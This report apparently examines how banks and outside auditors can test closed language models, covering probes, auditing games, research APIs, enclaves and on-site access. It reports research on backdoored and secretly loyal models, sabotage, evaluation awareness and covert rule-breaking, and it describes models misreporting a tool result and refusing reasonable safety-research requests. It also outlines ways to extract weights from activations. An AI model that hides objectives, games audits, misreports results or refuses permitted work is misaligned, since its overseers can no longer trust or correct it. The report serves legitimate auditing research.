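This protection also hinders honest testers. The bank's staff might want to replay a long conversation with one early sentence changed, so that the customer no longer mentions being short of money. Anthropic acknowledges that editing earlier messages has legitimate uses, and it lets customers drop the encrypted blocks and continue. The model then answers without its earlier reasoning, so the two versions differ in more than that one sentence. The staff would do better to run both versions from the start.

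Neither OpenAI's notice about GPT-6 Astra nor the reply on Google's forum gives a reason for dropping token probabilities. Concern about distillation is a more likely reason than the extraction attack, which the companies had already responded to in 2024. Both worries are much weaker for a single probe score, which carries far less information than a list of probabilities and takes almost no compute to return. Developers have good reason to keep the scores of misuse probes private, because an attacker could keep rewording a request until the score fell, but this hardly applies to a probe that detects whether a bank customer sounds worried about money.

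### Testing a published finding

Suppose the base model's developer publishes a finding that the model gives worse loan advice to customers who sound short of money. The researchers found the bias with an SAE, which the bank can't use, but the bank can test for the bias with the paired messages described earlier.

It needs enough of them. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference between two rates p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, it needs about

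n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

conversations in each group. If the assistant mentions the cheapest suitable loan to 80 per cent of customers who sound well off and 75 per cent of those who don't, n is about 1,090. (Comparing the replies pair by pair may reduce this.)

OpenAI charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6.1 Sol, so 2,180 conversations with 3,000 tokens in and 1,000 out would cost about $35. Judging the replies will cost the bank more, because someone who understands loans has to decide what counts as good advice and check a sample of the verdicts.

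The result holds only for the version the bank tested. OpenAI's "chat-latest" points to whichever model ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI replaced that model in June, August and October 2026, and recommends other models for products. Even a model with a fixed name can change. Three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in September, OpenAI fixed a bug that had impaired their understanding of images, and advised affected customers to rerun their evaluations. Customers got the fix without access to the model itself, but only those who had kept their tests could measure how it affected their products.

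If the bank finds no difference, it has some reason to think its assistant doesn't have the problem, at least on the questions it tried. The bank's assistant is a different system from the model the developer studied.

### Finding where the fault arises

Neumann and Singh describe the components that turn a foundation model into a finished product. System prompts and fine-tuning change how the model behaves. Retrieval adds documents to what it reads, and memory adds facts about the user. Filters remove some inputs or outputs. A host may also compress the model by quantisation, which means storing each weight with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. The compressed model's activations differ somewhat from the original's, and the customer may not know that the model has been compressed.

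These components also interact, so testing them one at a time can miss a fault. Neumann and Singh point out that using an open-weight model doesn't solve this problem, because the software around the model may still be opaque. A developer's findings about the model, including clean test results, can therefore be correct and still be a poor guide to how the product behaves.

The bank controls the document search, which could easily cause the bias. When a customer asks about a loan, the assistant searches the bank's documents for relevant pages. A worried message might bring up pages about debt and missed payments instead of the page that compares loans, and then even a fair model would give worse advice.

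The bank can check by swapping the documents. It sends the worried customer's message together with the pages that the search found for the well-off customer. The results might look like this hypothetical example:

| Customer's message | Retrieved documents | Replies that mention the cheapest suitable loan |
|---|---|---|
| Sounds well off | Those found for the well-off customer | 80% |
| Sounds short of money | Those found for the customer short of money | 55% |
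| Sounds short of money | Those found for the well-off customer | 76% |

Changing only the documents removes 21 of the gap's 25 percentage points, so the search causes most of the gap, and the bank can fix the search on its own. Swapping the documents follows the logic of circuit tracing but needs only text. If the gap had stayed near 25 points, the bank could have shown its vendor good, concrete evidence that the problem lay in the model or the instructions.

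### Changing the assistant

If the fault is in the model, the system prompt is the easiest thing to change, and changing it often works better than steering would. The bank could instruct the assistant to present the same loans in the same order to everyone who qualifies, then repeat the test.

Narrowing what the assistant may do is more reliable, because it works even if the bank has misunderstood the cause. The assistant could explain how early repayment works but refer every question about which loan to choose to staff. If it can also submit applications, the bank could require a person to approve each one. OpenAI recommends human approval for consequential actions even when its own monitoring is running. These limits reduce some of the savings the bank bought the assistant for.

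The bank could keep the assistant running and add checks outside the model. For each loan question, its software could remove the signs of money trouble from the message, send the edited version as a new conversation, and compare the two replies. If they recommend different loans, a person reviews them before the customer gets an answer. This is closer to what a probe would do than a set of test questions is, because it checks the actual conversation. It also about doubles the cost of those questions and raises false alarms, since a customer in difficulty sometimes should get different advice, such as the option of a payment holiday.

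Switching to another model is slower. The bank would have to persuade its vendor to change the base model or find another vendor. A different model may have the same bias, particularly if its developer trained it on similar data, and may have faults the old one lacked. The bank should run its whole set of tests on the new model, not just the pairs about loans.

Asking the provider for a fix takes little effort, and the bank's test pairs would make the request more persuasive by letting the vendor or developer reproduce the fault. But the bank can't make either of them act, and a developer with millions of users may not prioritize one bank's loan advice. The bank still needs one of the other measures while it waits.

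If the bank moved to an open-weight model, it or a vendor working for it could use every method available to users of such models. The bank would also have to run and secure the model, or pay someone to do it. The move is hard to justify for one fault that a prompt or a better search can fix. It makes more sense for a bank that expects to monitor many products for years.

### Deployers that ran models themselves

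Some deployers have used a model's internals by running an open-weight model for one part of the job. In 2025, the Japanese technology company Rakuten worked with Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, to detect personal data in users' messages to its AI agents. They could not train on real messages for privacy reasons, so they trained probes on synthetic examples and tested them on real messages. The probes used SAE features from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. They detected personal data much more reliably than the same model did when prompted to find it, and cost far less to run than a leading closed model used as a judge.

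Banks have shown interest too. *Beyond the black box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026), by two authors at Barclays, discusses the interpretability of language models in finance. An earlier version, from 2025, presents experiments on sentiment analysis, trading strategies, and detecting bias and hallucinations. These experiments suggest uses for a bank that holds a model's weights, but they are weaker evidence than Rakuten's test of a monitor on real customers' messages.

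The bank could use Rakuten's approach without giving up its closed assistant. It could run a small open-weight model on a copy of each conversation and train a probe to detect whether the customer sounds short of money. If the probe flagged 5 per cent of loan conversations, the bank would have to send a second, edited query for only those, which would make the outside check much cheaper.

A probe on a second, smaller model can detect only what is evident from the text. If the closed assistant considers a cheaper loan but doesn't mention it, the evidence is in the assistant's activations, and the smaller model receives only the finished reply.

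Goodfire also launched a commercial steering API, Ember, in December 2024. Customers could search for features in Llama models and strengthen or weaken them without their own hardware. Ember worked on open-weight models, so it saved customers effort but gave them no access to closed models. The provider can withdraw such a service, so building a product on it carries the same risk as building on OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

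### What cloud hosts could do with closed models

Cloud companies run many of the leading closed models. AWS's *Adaptive thinking* lists recent Claude models served on Amazon Bedrock, which has also offered OpenAI's models since June 2026. Google added Claude Fable 5.1 to its cloud catalogue in September, according to its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026).

Since the host's machines compute every activation, the host could in principle save activations, run a probe on them or add a steering vector. The developer can make this harder by requiring the host to use chips that keep a model's memory encrypted while it runs, and software that the developer has approved.

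Contracts between developers and cloud companies determine what the host may do, and these contracts are mostly private. Developers appear to keep a good deal of control over the models that cloud companies sell. For example, Anthropic's restrictions on encrypted reasoning apply to accounts on Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as well as on its own platform. A bank is therefore unlikely to get more access to Claude's internals by buying the model from a different host.

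A host would probably need the developer's agreement to sell probe scores for a closed model. On Bedrock, the developer can't enter the accounts where its model runs, so the two would have to cooperate. The developer could supply the probe, and the host could run it and pass the customer a score without revealing any activations. AWS doesn't need anyone's permission to do this for its own Nova models, and for open-weight models it only has to comply with the licence.

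### What people in the supply chain want to know

Many companies might not ask for such scores even if they became available. For *Understanding Stakeholders’ Perceptions and Needs Across the LLM Supply Chain*, Balayn, Corti and colleagues (2024) interviewed 71 people at ten private organisations that develop or use language models. They included engineers, designers, product managers, lawyers and end users. The table gives the share who raised each of several main needs, and what a company like the bank can get now.

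| What people wanted to know | Share who raised it | What an API deployer can get |
|---|---|---|
| How the developer designed the model | 53% | Whatever the developer publishes |
| The system's reasons for an output | 47% | At most a summary of the model's reasoning |
| The model's limits | 22% | Published test results, and its own tests |
| How the input and other information led to an output | 20% | Results of its own swapping tests |
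| How the developer handles customers' data | 20% | Contract terms and published policies |
| How the developer evaluated the model | 18% | Whatever the developer publishes |
| Where an error came from | 9% | Its own logs, and tests of each component |
| The model's confidence in an output | 2% | Estimates from repeated queries |

Most of these are requests for outside-the-box information, which a developer can supply as documents. The law already entitles some downstream firms to documentation. The request in the second row comes closest to what interpretability offers, and almost half of the participants raised it. Very few asked for the model's confidence, which token probabilities roughly measure.

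The figures are a rough guide, since Balayn and colleagues recruited participants through their own professional networks. The percentages count what came up in conversations of about 45 minutes, so a low figure doesn't mean the information is useless. Some deployers admitted they didn't know what harms AI systems might cause and so didn't know what to ask. If the bank's staff had never heard of emergent misalignment, they would have no reason to ask the vendor whether it had screened its training data.

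## What internal access adds to an auditor's results

An auditor who can only query a model may miss faults that someone with access to its internals would find. Casper and colleagues give two reasons. A language model accepts too many inputs to test them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. And when a test does reveal a failure, the output often doesn't show the cause. Later experiments support both points for some faults, but in several direct comparisons, auditors with internal access did no better than auditors without it.

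### What questions alone can find

Suppose that a fault appears in a share p of the inputs an auditor draws from. The chance that n independent tests all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault appears in a fraction p of test conversations, the auditor needs about 3/p tests to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. That means 300 tests if the fault affects one conversation in a hundred, and 3 million if it affects one in a million. If the fault needs a trigger that none of the auditor's inputs contains, p is zero and no number of tests will find it.

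An auditor can easily cover a small model with few inputs by querying it. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare from 25 facts about each patient. They made 24 copies, planted one fault in each, such as underestimating the risk for a particular group, and had GPT-6 Astra audit all 32 models through their predictions alone. It found the planted fault in 69 of 72 runs. It also reported many other problems, but of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60 per cent failed, mostly because they described something real but too small to count.

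Access to the weights hardly helped on the two neural networks where Liu and Yang tried it. With the weights, GPT-6 Astra's descriptions accounted for 95.1 per cent of the variation in the networks' predictions, compared with 94.7 per cent without them. Neither network had a planted fault, though, so this doesn't show whether weights would help an auditor find one. The groups with underestimated risk also made up 6 to 13 per cent of patients, so an auditor would come across them quickly.

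Faults in language models can be much narrower. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, fine-tuned Qwen models to be secretly loyal to one politician. The models encouraged extreme acts when a user already held extreme views that would benefit the politician, and otherwise behaved like normal assistants. In suitable conversations, the three main models showed the loyalty about 70 per cent of the time.

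The researchers then tried five questioning techniques to reveal the loyalty, with 30 replies for each. The techniques detected nothing when the questions assumed only that the model might have a secret loyalty, or when they described the kind of user who triggered it. When the questions named the politician, the best technique detected the loyalty in 17 per cent of replies.

An auditor who doesn't know which politician the model is loyal to could try many names. With 100 politicians, 100 kinds of user and 20 conversations for each combination, the search would take 200,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider such searches impractical. Part of the difficulty may come from their models, which showed the loyalty less reliably in an automated auditor's conversations than in the original test set. They didn't try white-box methods. They note that linear probes have detected simpler hidden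 triggers, but say it is unknown whether probes would work on models trained adversarially to deceive.

Testing can also mislead because the result depends on which questions the auditor asks. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the tests could correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. If the bank's vendor saw the auditor's paired loan messages in advance, it could train the assistant to answer those pairs alike. The auditor can guard against this without internal access by keeping a set of messages private.

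### Whether weights or training data made the difference

In an auditing game, researchers give a model a known fault and ask auditors to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes the best-known game. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained partly on documents about a made-up Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One was a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught the target to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why. Auditors had to work out that the model was trying to please reward models, whatever the user wanted.

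Three of the four teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only query the model, and it failed. Because that team lacked both the weights and the data, the game couldn't show which of the two mattered.

AI agents have since replayed the game many times, which lets researchers add or remove one tool at a time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported in 2025 that a single agent won 13 per cent of the time. Agents often fixated on their early guesses, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the win rate to 42 per cent. Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were both key to winning.

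The interpretability tools may have worked largely by leading the agents to the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that agents could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained on text that left out the made-up study. The successful kind of autoencoder may amount to a complicated search engine for incriminating documents, and an outside auditor couldn't train one without the developer's data.

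Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore reran the game in 2026 with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) and an SAE trained only on general text. According to Anthropic, agents with no access to the training data found the hidden objective 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the NLA and less than 3 per cent of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate in it, and read NLA descriptions that linked the chocolate to known biases of reward models. The SAE showed a feature for chocolate in recipes but nothing that connected it to reward models.

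This is good evidence that internals can partly make up for missing training data. The auditor needs a lot of access to get this benefit, since the researchers built the NLA from the misaligned model's own weights. They also had to choose the right layer, because an NLA trained on a later layer described particular biases but never mentioned reward models. The NLA helped agents explain the odd habits they found in conversation with the model, but it didn't help them find many more.

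Training data worked even better, but only when the agents searched the right part, and a real auditor wouldn't know which part that was. Agents that had only the data from the first stage of training, which contained the made-up study, often searched for "reward model" and found the study almost at once. The NLA added nothing for them. Agents that also had the data from later stages did worse, because they assumed the fault came from those stages and mostly searched there.

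Lamerton and Roger had similar success with training data. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate how worrying 100 random training conversations were. In a dataset where one conversation in eight taught the secret loyalty, seven conversations got the highest rating, and five of those were harmful. In a dataset where one in 32 did, three got the highest rating, and one was harmful. Haiku probably missed more than half of the harmful conversations in the first sample, but finding one would be enough to start an investigation. These conversations were easy to spot because they openly encouraged violence. The same check would miss the lists of numbers that pass on a liking for owls.

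### A comparison of auditing tools

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared black-box and white-box tools on far more models. The researchers gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some copies learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents that described it. The researchers then trained each copy not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. This produced 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

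An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. In each run it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent could always chat with the model normally, and in most runs it had one extra tool.

Three of the tools change how text reaches the model. The agent can choose the first words of the model's reply, have the model write the user's next message, or have it continue plain text outside the chat format. Each can get the model to produce things it has learned not to say as an assistant. In an improved version of these tools, a second language model writes many varied prompts, and the agent gets all the results at once.

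| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with prompts from a second model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a second model | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the reply, with prompts from a second model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the second model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of another automated auditor's conversations | 30.9% |
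| Steering the model towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

The best results all came from tools that need no activations. An ordinary chat service may not support these tools, because they require control over the input format. An auditor could ask a developer for that control, which would put the weights at much less risk than white-box access.

White-box tools raised the agent's success rate on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, from 40.2 per cent with chat alone to an average of 46.9 per cent with the five tools. On models that had learned from conversations and had the weaker training, the rate stayed at about 34 per cent. On models with the stronger training, it was 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points lower with white-box tools than with chat alone. The hardest group had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, and no tool,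 white-box or black-box, improved on chat there by more than 2.1 points.

The agent often had the evidence and failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The SAE showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong hint, but the agent asked general questions about coding puzzles and missed the cheating. Steering models towards honesty misled the agent, because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have. Agents also neglected black-box tools. In two-thirds of the runs where they could have the model continue plain text, they never did.

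In other runs, a white-box tool gave the agent the idea it needed. The agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with an SAE, and 14 with an activation oracle. Two of the improved black-box tools reached 15.

These results compare tools used by one fairly small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may make better use of raw evidence. They also trained in the hidden behaviours by narrow fine-tuning, which tends to leave clear traces in the activations and so should have favoured the white-box tools. But none of those tools compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. In the experiments by Minder and colleagues described earlier, an agent with that comparison identified the subject of the fine-tuning far more often than an agent that could only chat with the model. An auditor needs white-box access to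 both versions for this comparison, so they can't make it if the developer shares only the finished model.

Black-box access doesn't reliably succeed either. In a separate auditing game, it was insufficient to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

Having a person read the transcripts can help more than any extra tool. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations, but its scores and summary report exposed only one of the three saboteurs. A researcher then spent up to two hours on the results and classified all five models correctly, largely by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

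Individual conversations already contained the evidence against the other two saboteurs, but averaging across conversations had obscured it. None of the saboteurs had learned to hide what it was doing, so the experiment shows only that a behavioural audit can catch an obvious fault.

### When a model recognises the audit

Evaluation awareness has already stopped one outside audit from reaching a conclusion. Apollo Research received an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, and another two days later. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model very often said it was being tested. Apollo judged that its tests could provide little evidence about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would have taken a long time to develop. It gave no formal assessment and asked readers not to treat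 the testing as evidence for or against the model.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the same model for three working days and found that it mentioned being tested at a very different rate. In the Institute's simulations of AI safety research, Opus 4.6 did so in 2.3 per cent of interactions, compared with 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5 and 11.4 per cent for Sonnet 4.5. But when the Institute showed the models a real conversation and a simulated one and asked which was the test, Opus 4.6 was right 80 per cent of the time, against 72 and 62 per cent for the older models. Opus 4.6 was better at recognising tests but, in this setting, less likely to mention them, so an auditor who only counted mentions would have concluded that it was worse at recognising them.

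The Institute measured this ability with queries alone. This shows whether a model can recognise a test when asked, but not whether it did so while taking the test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a follow-up question lets the model put together clues it hadn't combined earlier, and that the answer is useful only if the model is honest. Reading the activations from the original conversation avoids some of these problems.

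An auditor has to intervene to find out whether recognising a test changes what a model does. When Apollo Research removed o3's written speculation about being tested, in the experiment described earlier, covert rule-breaking rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. An auditor who had recorded only the first figure would have reported little more than half the rate that o3 showed without that speculation.

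The experiment needed the raw chain of thought and a way to change it, but not weights or activations. Apollo Research notes that this goes beyond standard black-box access. The method can't remove awareness that the model never writes down. Anthropic tried to weaken unwritten awareness as well in its experiments on Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, but that required changing the activations.

Apollo Research and AVERI, an AI auditing institute, argue from these results that outside auditors should get the raw chain of thought, the ability to fine-tune, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, and intermediate activations. If a developer uses steering vectors to reduce evaluation awareness in its own tests, they want auditors to have an equivalent service. The developer could run the steering, so auditors wouldn't need a copy of the weights. Apollo Research would benefit commercially from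 this access, but the o3 figures are a good reason to let auditors at least edit the model's reasoning. The evidence for steering comes from the developers' own experiments, which no outside auditor has repeated on a closed model.

More realistic tests might reduce the problem without access to internals. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an automated auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*. In audits for reward hacking, the score for how closely its test conversations resembled real use rose from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent, but the rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. Perhaps the less realistic tests had missed little reward hacking, or perhaps the improved ones were still too easy to recognise as tests.

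### Explaining a failure

Casper and colleagues also argue that auditors need access to a model's internals to explain the failures they find. In one test from Anthropic's audit of Opus 4.6, for example, a tool returned 492 as the answer to a maths problem whose correct answer was 491. The model told the user that the tool had returned 491. SAE features related to deception were active, which suggested that the model might be misreporting the result on purpose.

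Circuit tracing pointed to a less worrying cause. The model had already worked out 491 while reading the problem, and this answer outweighed the tool's when the model wrote its reply. Features for deception were active after it gave the number, as if it then recognised that its report was false. An auditor without access to the model's internals could have tested this explanation by having the tool return something the model couldn't work out for itself, but would first have had to think of the explanation, which here came from the circuit tracing.

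A larger experiment found no such benefit. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of unexpected behaviours and tested what caused them by editing the prompts. In one case, a model made a coding mistake, apparently because two parameters had misleading names, so renaming them should prevent the mistake. For each behaviour, they ran the model 30 times on the edited prompt and counted how often the behaviour still appeared.

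Claude Opus 4.8 then tried to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Some copies saw only the transcript, and others could also use an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE. None of the tools improved the predictions. This held for two target models and for predictors from three model families. The tools' output usually described the behaviour and the relevant part of the prompt, both already visible in the transcript, but almost never linked them as cause and effect.

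Most of the behaviours were simple, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the tools may do better on more sophisticated ones, such as a model writing code to fool a grader. They still advise treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive only. They also suggest that system cards separate what the tools revealed from what a reader could have seen in the transcript. The same practice would help an auditor justify a request for activations. Their comparison didn't include circuit tracing, so the result isn't evidence against Anthropic's explanation of the 491.

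An auditor can test the suspected cause of many failures directly by editing the prompt and running the model again, which takes less work than any internal method. This works less well when the suspected cause is something like an intention to deceive, because no prompt edit cleanly isolates it.

### Which access each audit question needs

| Audit question | Access that the evidence supports |
|---|---|
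| Does the product treat two groups of customers differently? | Queries to the finished product |
| Which part of the prompt causes a known failure? | Queries with edited prompts |
| Does the model have a hidden objective or trigger that nobody has described? | Training data, if the auditor can search the right part; activations if the data is missing or looks harmless |
| Do good test results depend on the model recognising the test? | Editable reasoning where the model writes its suspicions down; the ability to change activations where it doesn't |
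| What inside the model produced an unexpected answer? | White-box access, with follow-up tests |
| Are the developer's safeguards and internal tests as good as it claims? | Documents, test records and conversations with staff |

An auditor can bring about a correction using only queries. The UK AI Security Institute noticed that Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often refused reasonable requests to help with AI safety research. Anthropic reproduced the refusals in its own test, where the refusal rate fell from around 60 per cent in those models to 14 per cent in Opus 4.6. Activations helped Anthropic confirm that the models mistook the requests for harmful ones, but the Institute had found the problem without them.

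To answer questions about the developer itself, an auditor needs to read documents and talk to people. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. The report claimed, among other things, that the model's limited abilities, combined with Anthropic's security and monitoring, make it very difficult for the model to take ambitious harmful actions. An auditor with full white-box access to Opus 4.6 still couldn't tell from the model whether Anthropic's monitoring works as described.

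The bank's auditor can test for biased loan advice with paired messages. It should also ask the bank for its document search logs, since the search may be causing the bias, and ask the vendor for the fine-tuning conversations. Activations would be worth requesting if the assistant seemed to recognise the test messages, or if someone had reason to suspect a hidden trigger in the base model. If the vendor used a hosted fine-tuning service, the auditor would have to ask the developer or the host for the activations.

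## Giving auditors access to a closed model

A developer can let an auditor analyse a model's activations without giving them a copy of the weights. It can run the auditor's analysis on its own servers, load the model and the auditor's tests into a secure enclave that hides each side's data from the other, or have the auditor work in its offices. During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic moved towards on-site work. Auditors gained more access to unreleased models, training records and raw reasoning, but mostly not to activations.

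### A research API

Suppose the bank's auditor wants to know whether the assistant's base model represents that a customer is short of money before it recommends a loan. The auditor sends the developer 500 labelled messages through a research API and asks for a probe at a certain layer. The developer's server fits the probe and returns its error rate. The auditor can then send new conversations and get a score for each, while the weights stay on the server.

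The requests that the API accepts determine what else the auditor can compute. A fixed set of requests might include probe scores, SAE features and steering at one layer. That would be enough for much ordinary auditing, but not for circuit tracing, which requires many small interventions that depend on earlier results. An API that runs the auditor's own code and provides gradients gives the auditor the "de facto" white-box access that Casper and colleagues describe.

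Returning raw activations can give away weights. Many steps inside a model multiply a vector x by a weight matrix W to produce y = Wx. An auditor who receives both x and y for many tokens can set the vectors side by side as matrices X and Y. Then

Y = W X, and so W = Y Xᵀ (X Xᵀ)⁻¹

provided that X has as many independent columns as x has entries. At a width of 8,192, that could take as few as 8,192 tokens, or nine conversations of a thousand tokens each, although rounding would make the copy imperfect. Carlini and colleagues recovered a closed model's final matrix only up to an unknown mixing of its columns, because they saw only what came out of it. Someone who also sees what goes in doesn't have that problem. The developer can prevent the attack by returning activations from only one point in the model, or by returning only scores.

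An API that runs outside code could also leak weights, because the code could copy them into its output and label them as scores. A daily cap on output limits the damage. The weights of Llama-3.3-70B take up about 140 GB, so at 100 MB a day a thief would need nearly four years to copy them. The same cap would let an honest auditor collect probe scores for 50 million tokens a day. It would not protect small secrets, such as the model's width.

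The auditor takes a risk too. The developer can read every test question sent to its server and could train the next version to answer those questions well. The auditor also has to trust that the server ran the model customers use and not a better-behaved one.

The computing for a probe costs little. At OpenAI's input price for GPT-6.1 Sol, the 500 messages would cost about a dollar if each had a thousand tokens. The developer would spend far more on engineers, because the software that serves customers normally discards activations after using them, and the engineers would have to build and secure a version that keeps them. Many auditors could then share that version.

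### A secure enclave

A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that keeps its memory encrypted, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The chip also signs a fingerprint of the software it has loaded. The developer and the auditor agree on a program, and each then checks that the chip's fingerprint matches that program's. If it does, the developer sends a key that decrypts the weights, and the auditor sends one that decrypts the test questions. The program runs, and only the results that both sides agreed to release leave the enclave.

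Because the audit runs in a secure enclave, the developer never sees the auditor's questions. The auditor can also check which model ran, but only if the developer has published a fingerprint of the weights it serves to customers and can show that the fingerprint is genuine. Otherwise the enclave proves only that the agreed program ran on some model, which may not be the one customers use.

In principle, an auditor's program running in an enclave can compute anything that the weights allow. But the developer has to read each new version to make sure it doesn't leak weights, so an enclave suits a fixed test better than an open-ended search. In an open-ended search, auditors choose each step after seeing the result of the last, and they will make little progress in a week if the developer has to approve every step.

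Apart from the agreed results, the main way for weights to leak is through flaws in the chips. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from enclaves, for example by measuring how long operations take. A leading model also runs on many chips at once, so every chip and the connections between them must be protected.

### On-site work

Of the three arrangements, only working in the developer's offices lets an auditor use the tools that the developer's researchers use, if the developer provides accounts, and ask the people who built a training task what it was meant to teach.

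An auditor who works on-site may still be unable to see a model's activations, because the developer decides which systems the auditor's account can open. On-site access may therefore be anything from black-box to white-box.

The weights are fairly safe if the auditor works only on the developer's devices. The larger worry is that auditors will remember confidential information, such as an unpublished training method. Developers try to limit this risk with confidentiality agreements, staff screening and redactions, which can also stop the auditor from publishing evidence. Auditors and developer staff who share an office for months may also become reluctant to embarrass one another.

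On-site work takes the most staff time. A team of six that stays for four months uses 24 person-months on one company, and few auditing organisations could do that at several companies at once.

| Arrangement | What the auditor can compute | What could leak | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research API with a fixed menu | Probe scores, features and perhaps steering | Little if it returns only scores; the developer sees the tests | Building the service |
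| Research API that runs the auditor's code | Up to everything that white-box access allows | Weights hidden in the output, unless the developer caps it | Building the service and checking the code |
| Secure enclave | Whatever the agreed program does | The agreed results, and secrets exposed by flaws in the chips | Protected hardware and review of every program |
| On-site work | Whatever the auditor's account allows | What staff learn and remember | Skilled people's time |

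A developer can give some auditors on-site access and let others choose from a set of probe scores. A bank's auditor, for example, would be unlikely to get on-site access at OpenAI, but could use probe scores that an auditor with that access had checked.

### How access widened during 2026

At the end of 2025, outside auditors mostly tested models shortly before release and published what the developer approved. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes this system. OpenAI gave outside organisations early checkpoints of GPT-5. Organisations testing for cyber and biological risks also got versions without the safety measures, and several others could read the raw chain of thought.

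OpenAI reviewed and approved its auditors' publications for confidentiality and accuracy. Under contract excerpts that OpenAI released, confidential information includes the outputs of non-public models, which cover any version or snapshot that the public can't use on the date of publication. An auditor who tested an early checkpoint that was never released could therefore need written permission to publish the results even after the product had launched.

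In one arrangement from this period, outsiders did hardly any testing. Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as dangerous as possible, to learn what a malicious user might achieve. Few outsiders had the infrastructure to repeat the work, so OpenAI spent several weeks sharing its methods and results with reviewers and asking for criticism. Their comments changed the final fine-tuning process. This required outside-the-box access and a developer willing to redo its experiment.

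In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues reported that no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model and that some evaluators had less than a week for testing. In February and March, METR ran a pilot in which four companies gave it access to internal models, including their raw reasoning. Access to internal models matters because a company's own staff may use a powerful model for weeks or months before the public can.

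METR also got non-public documents from Anthropic when it reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report. They concerned Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. A company that knows an auditor may publish such a conclusion has a reason to improve its argument, which it wouldn't have if it could block publication.

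OpenAI kept more control over METR's June assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave METR the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought and updated answers to questions about its practices. But METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post.

Other companies also gave outsiders access. In May, Apollo Research tested Meta's Muse Spark for sabotage and deliberate underperformance, among other things. Apollo's *Scheming research* reports that the model had the highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had ever observed. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* notes that xAI has given METR access to its models and free use of them. In 2025, METR was also able to test models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement, because the models' weights were open.

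### The September pledges

In the summer of 2026, autonomous systems at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a final checkpoint could have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It gives three reasons for earlier and deeper access. First, some of the worst risks may come from a model that a company uses internally, which might, for instance, interfere with its successor's training. Second, many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Third, models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

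Anthropic promised to host embedded evaluators, auditors whose staff work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees. On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, similarly pledged "employee-like access". xAI founder Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also called for outside organisations to work inside AI companies.

Six days later, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on what such evaluators would need. The signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Some of the others work for auditing organisations and stand to gain from better access.

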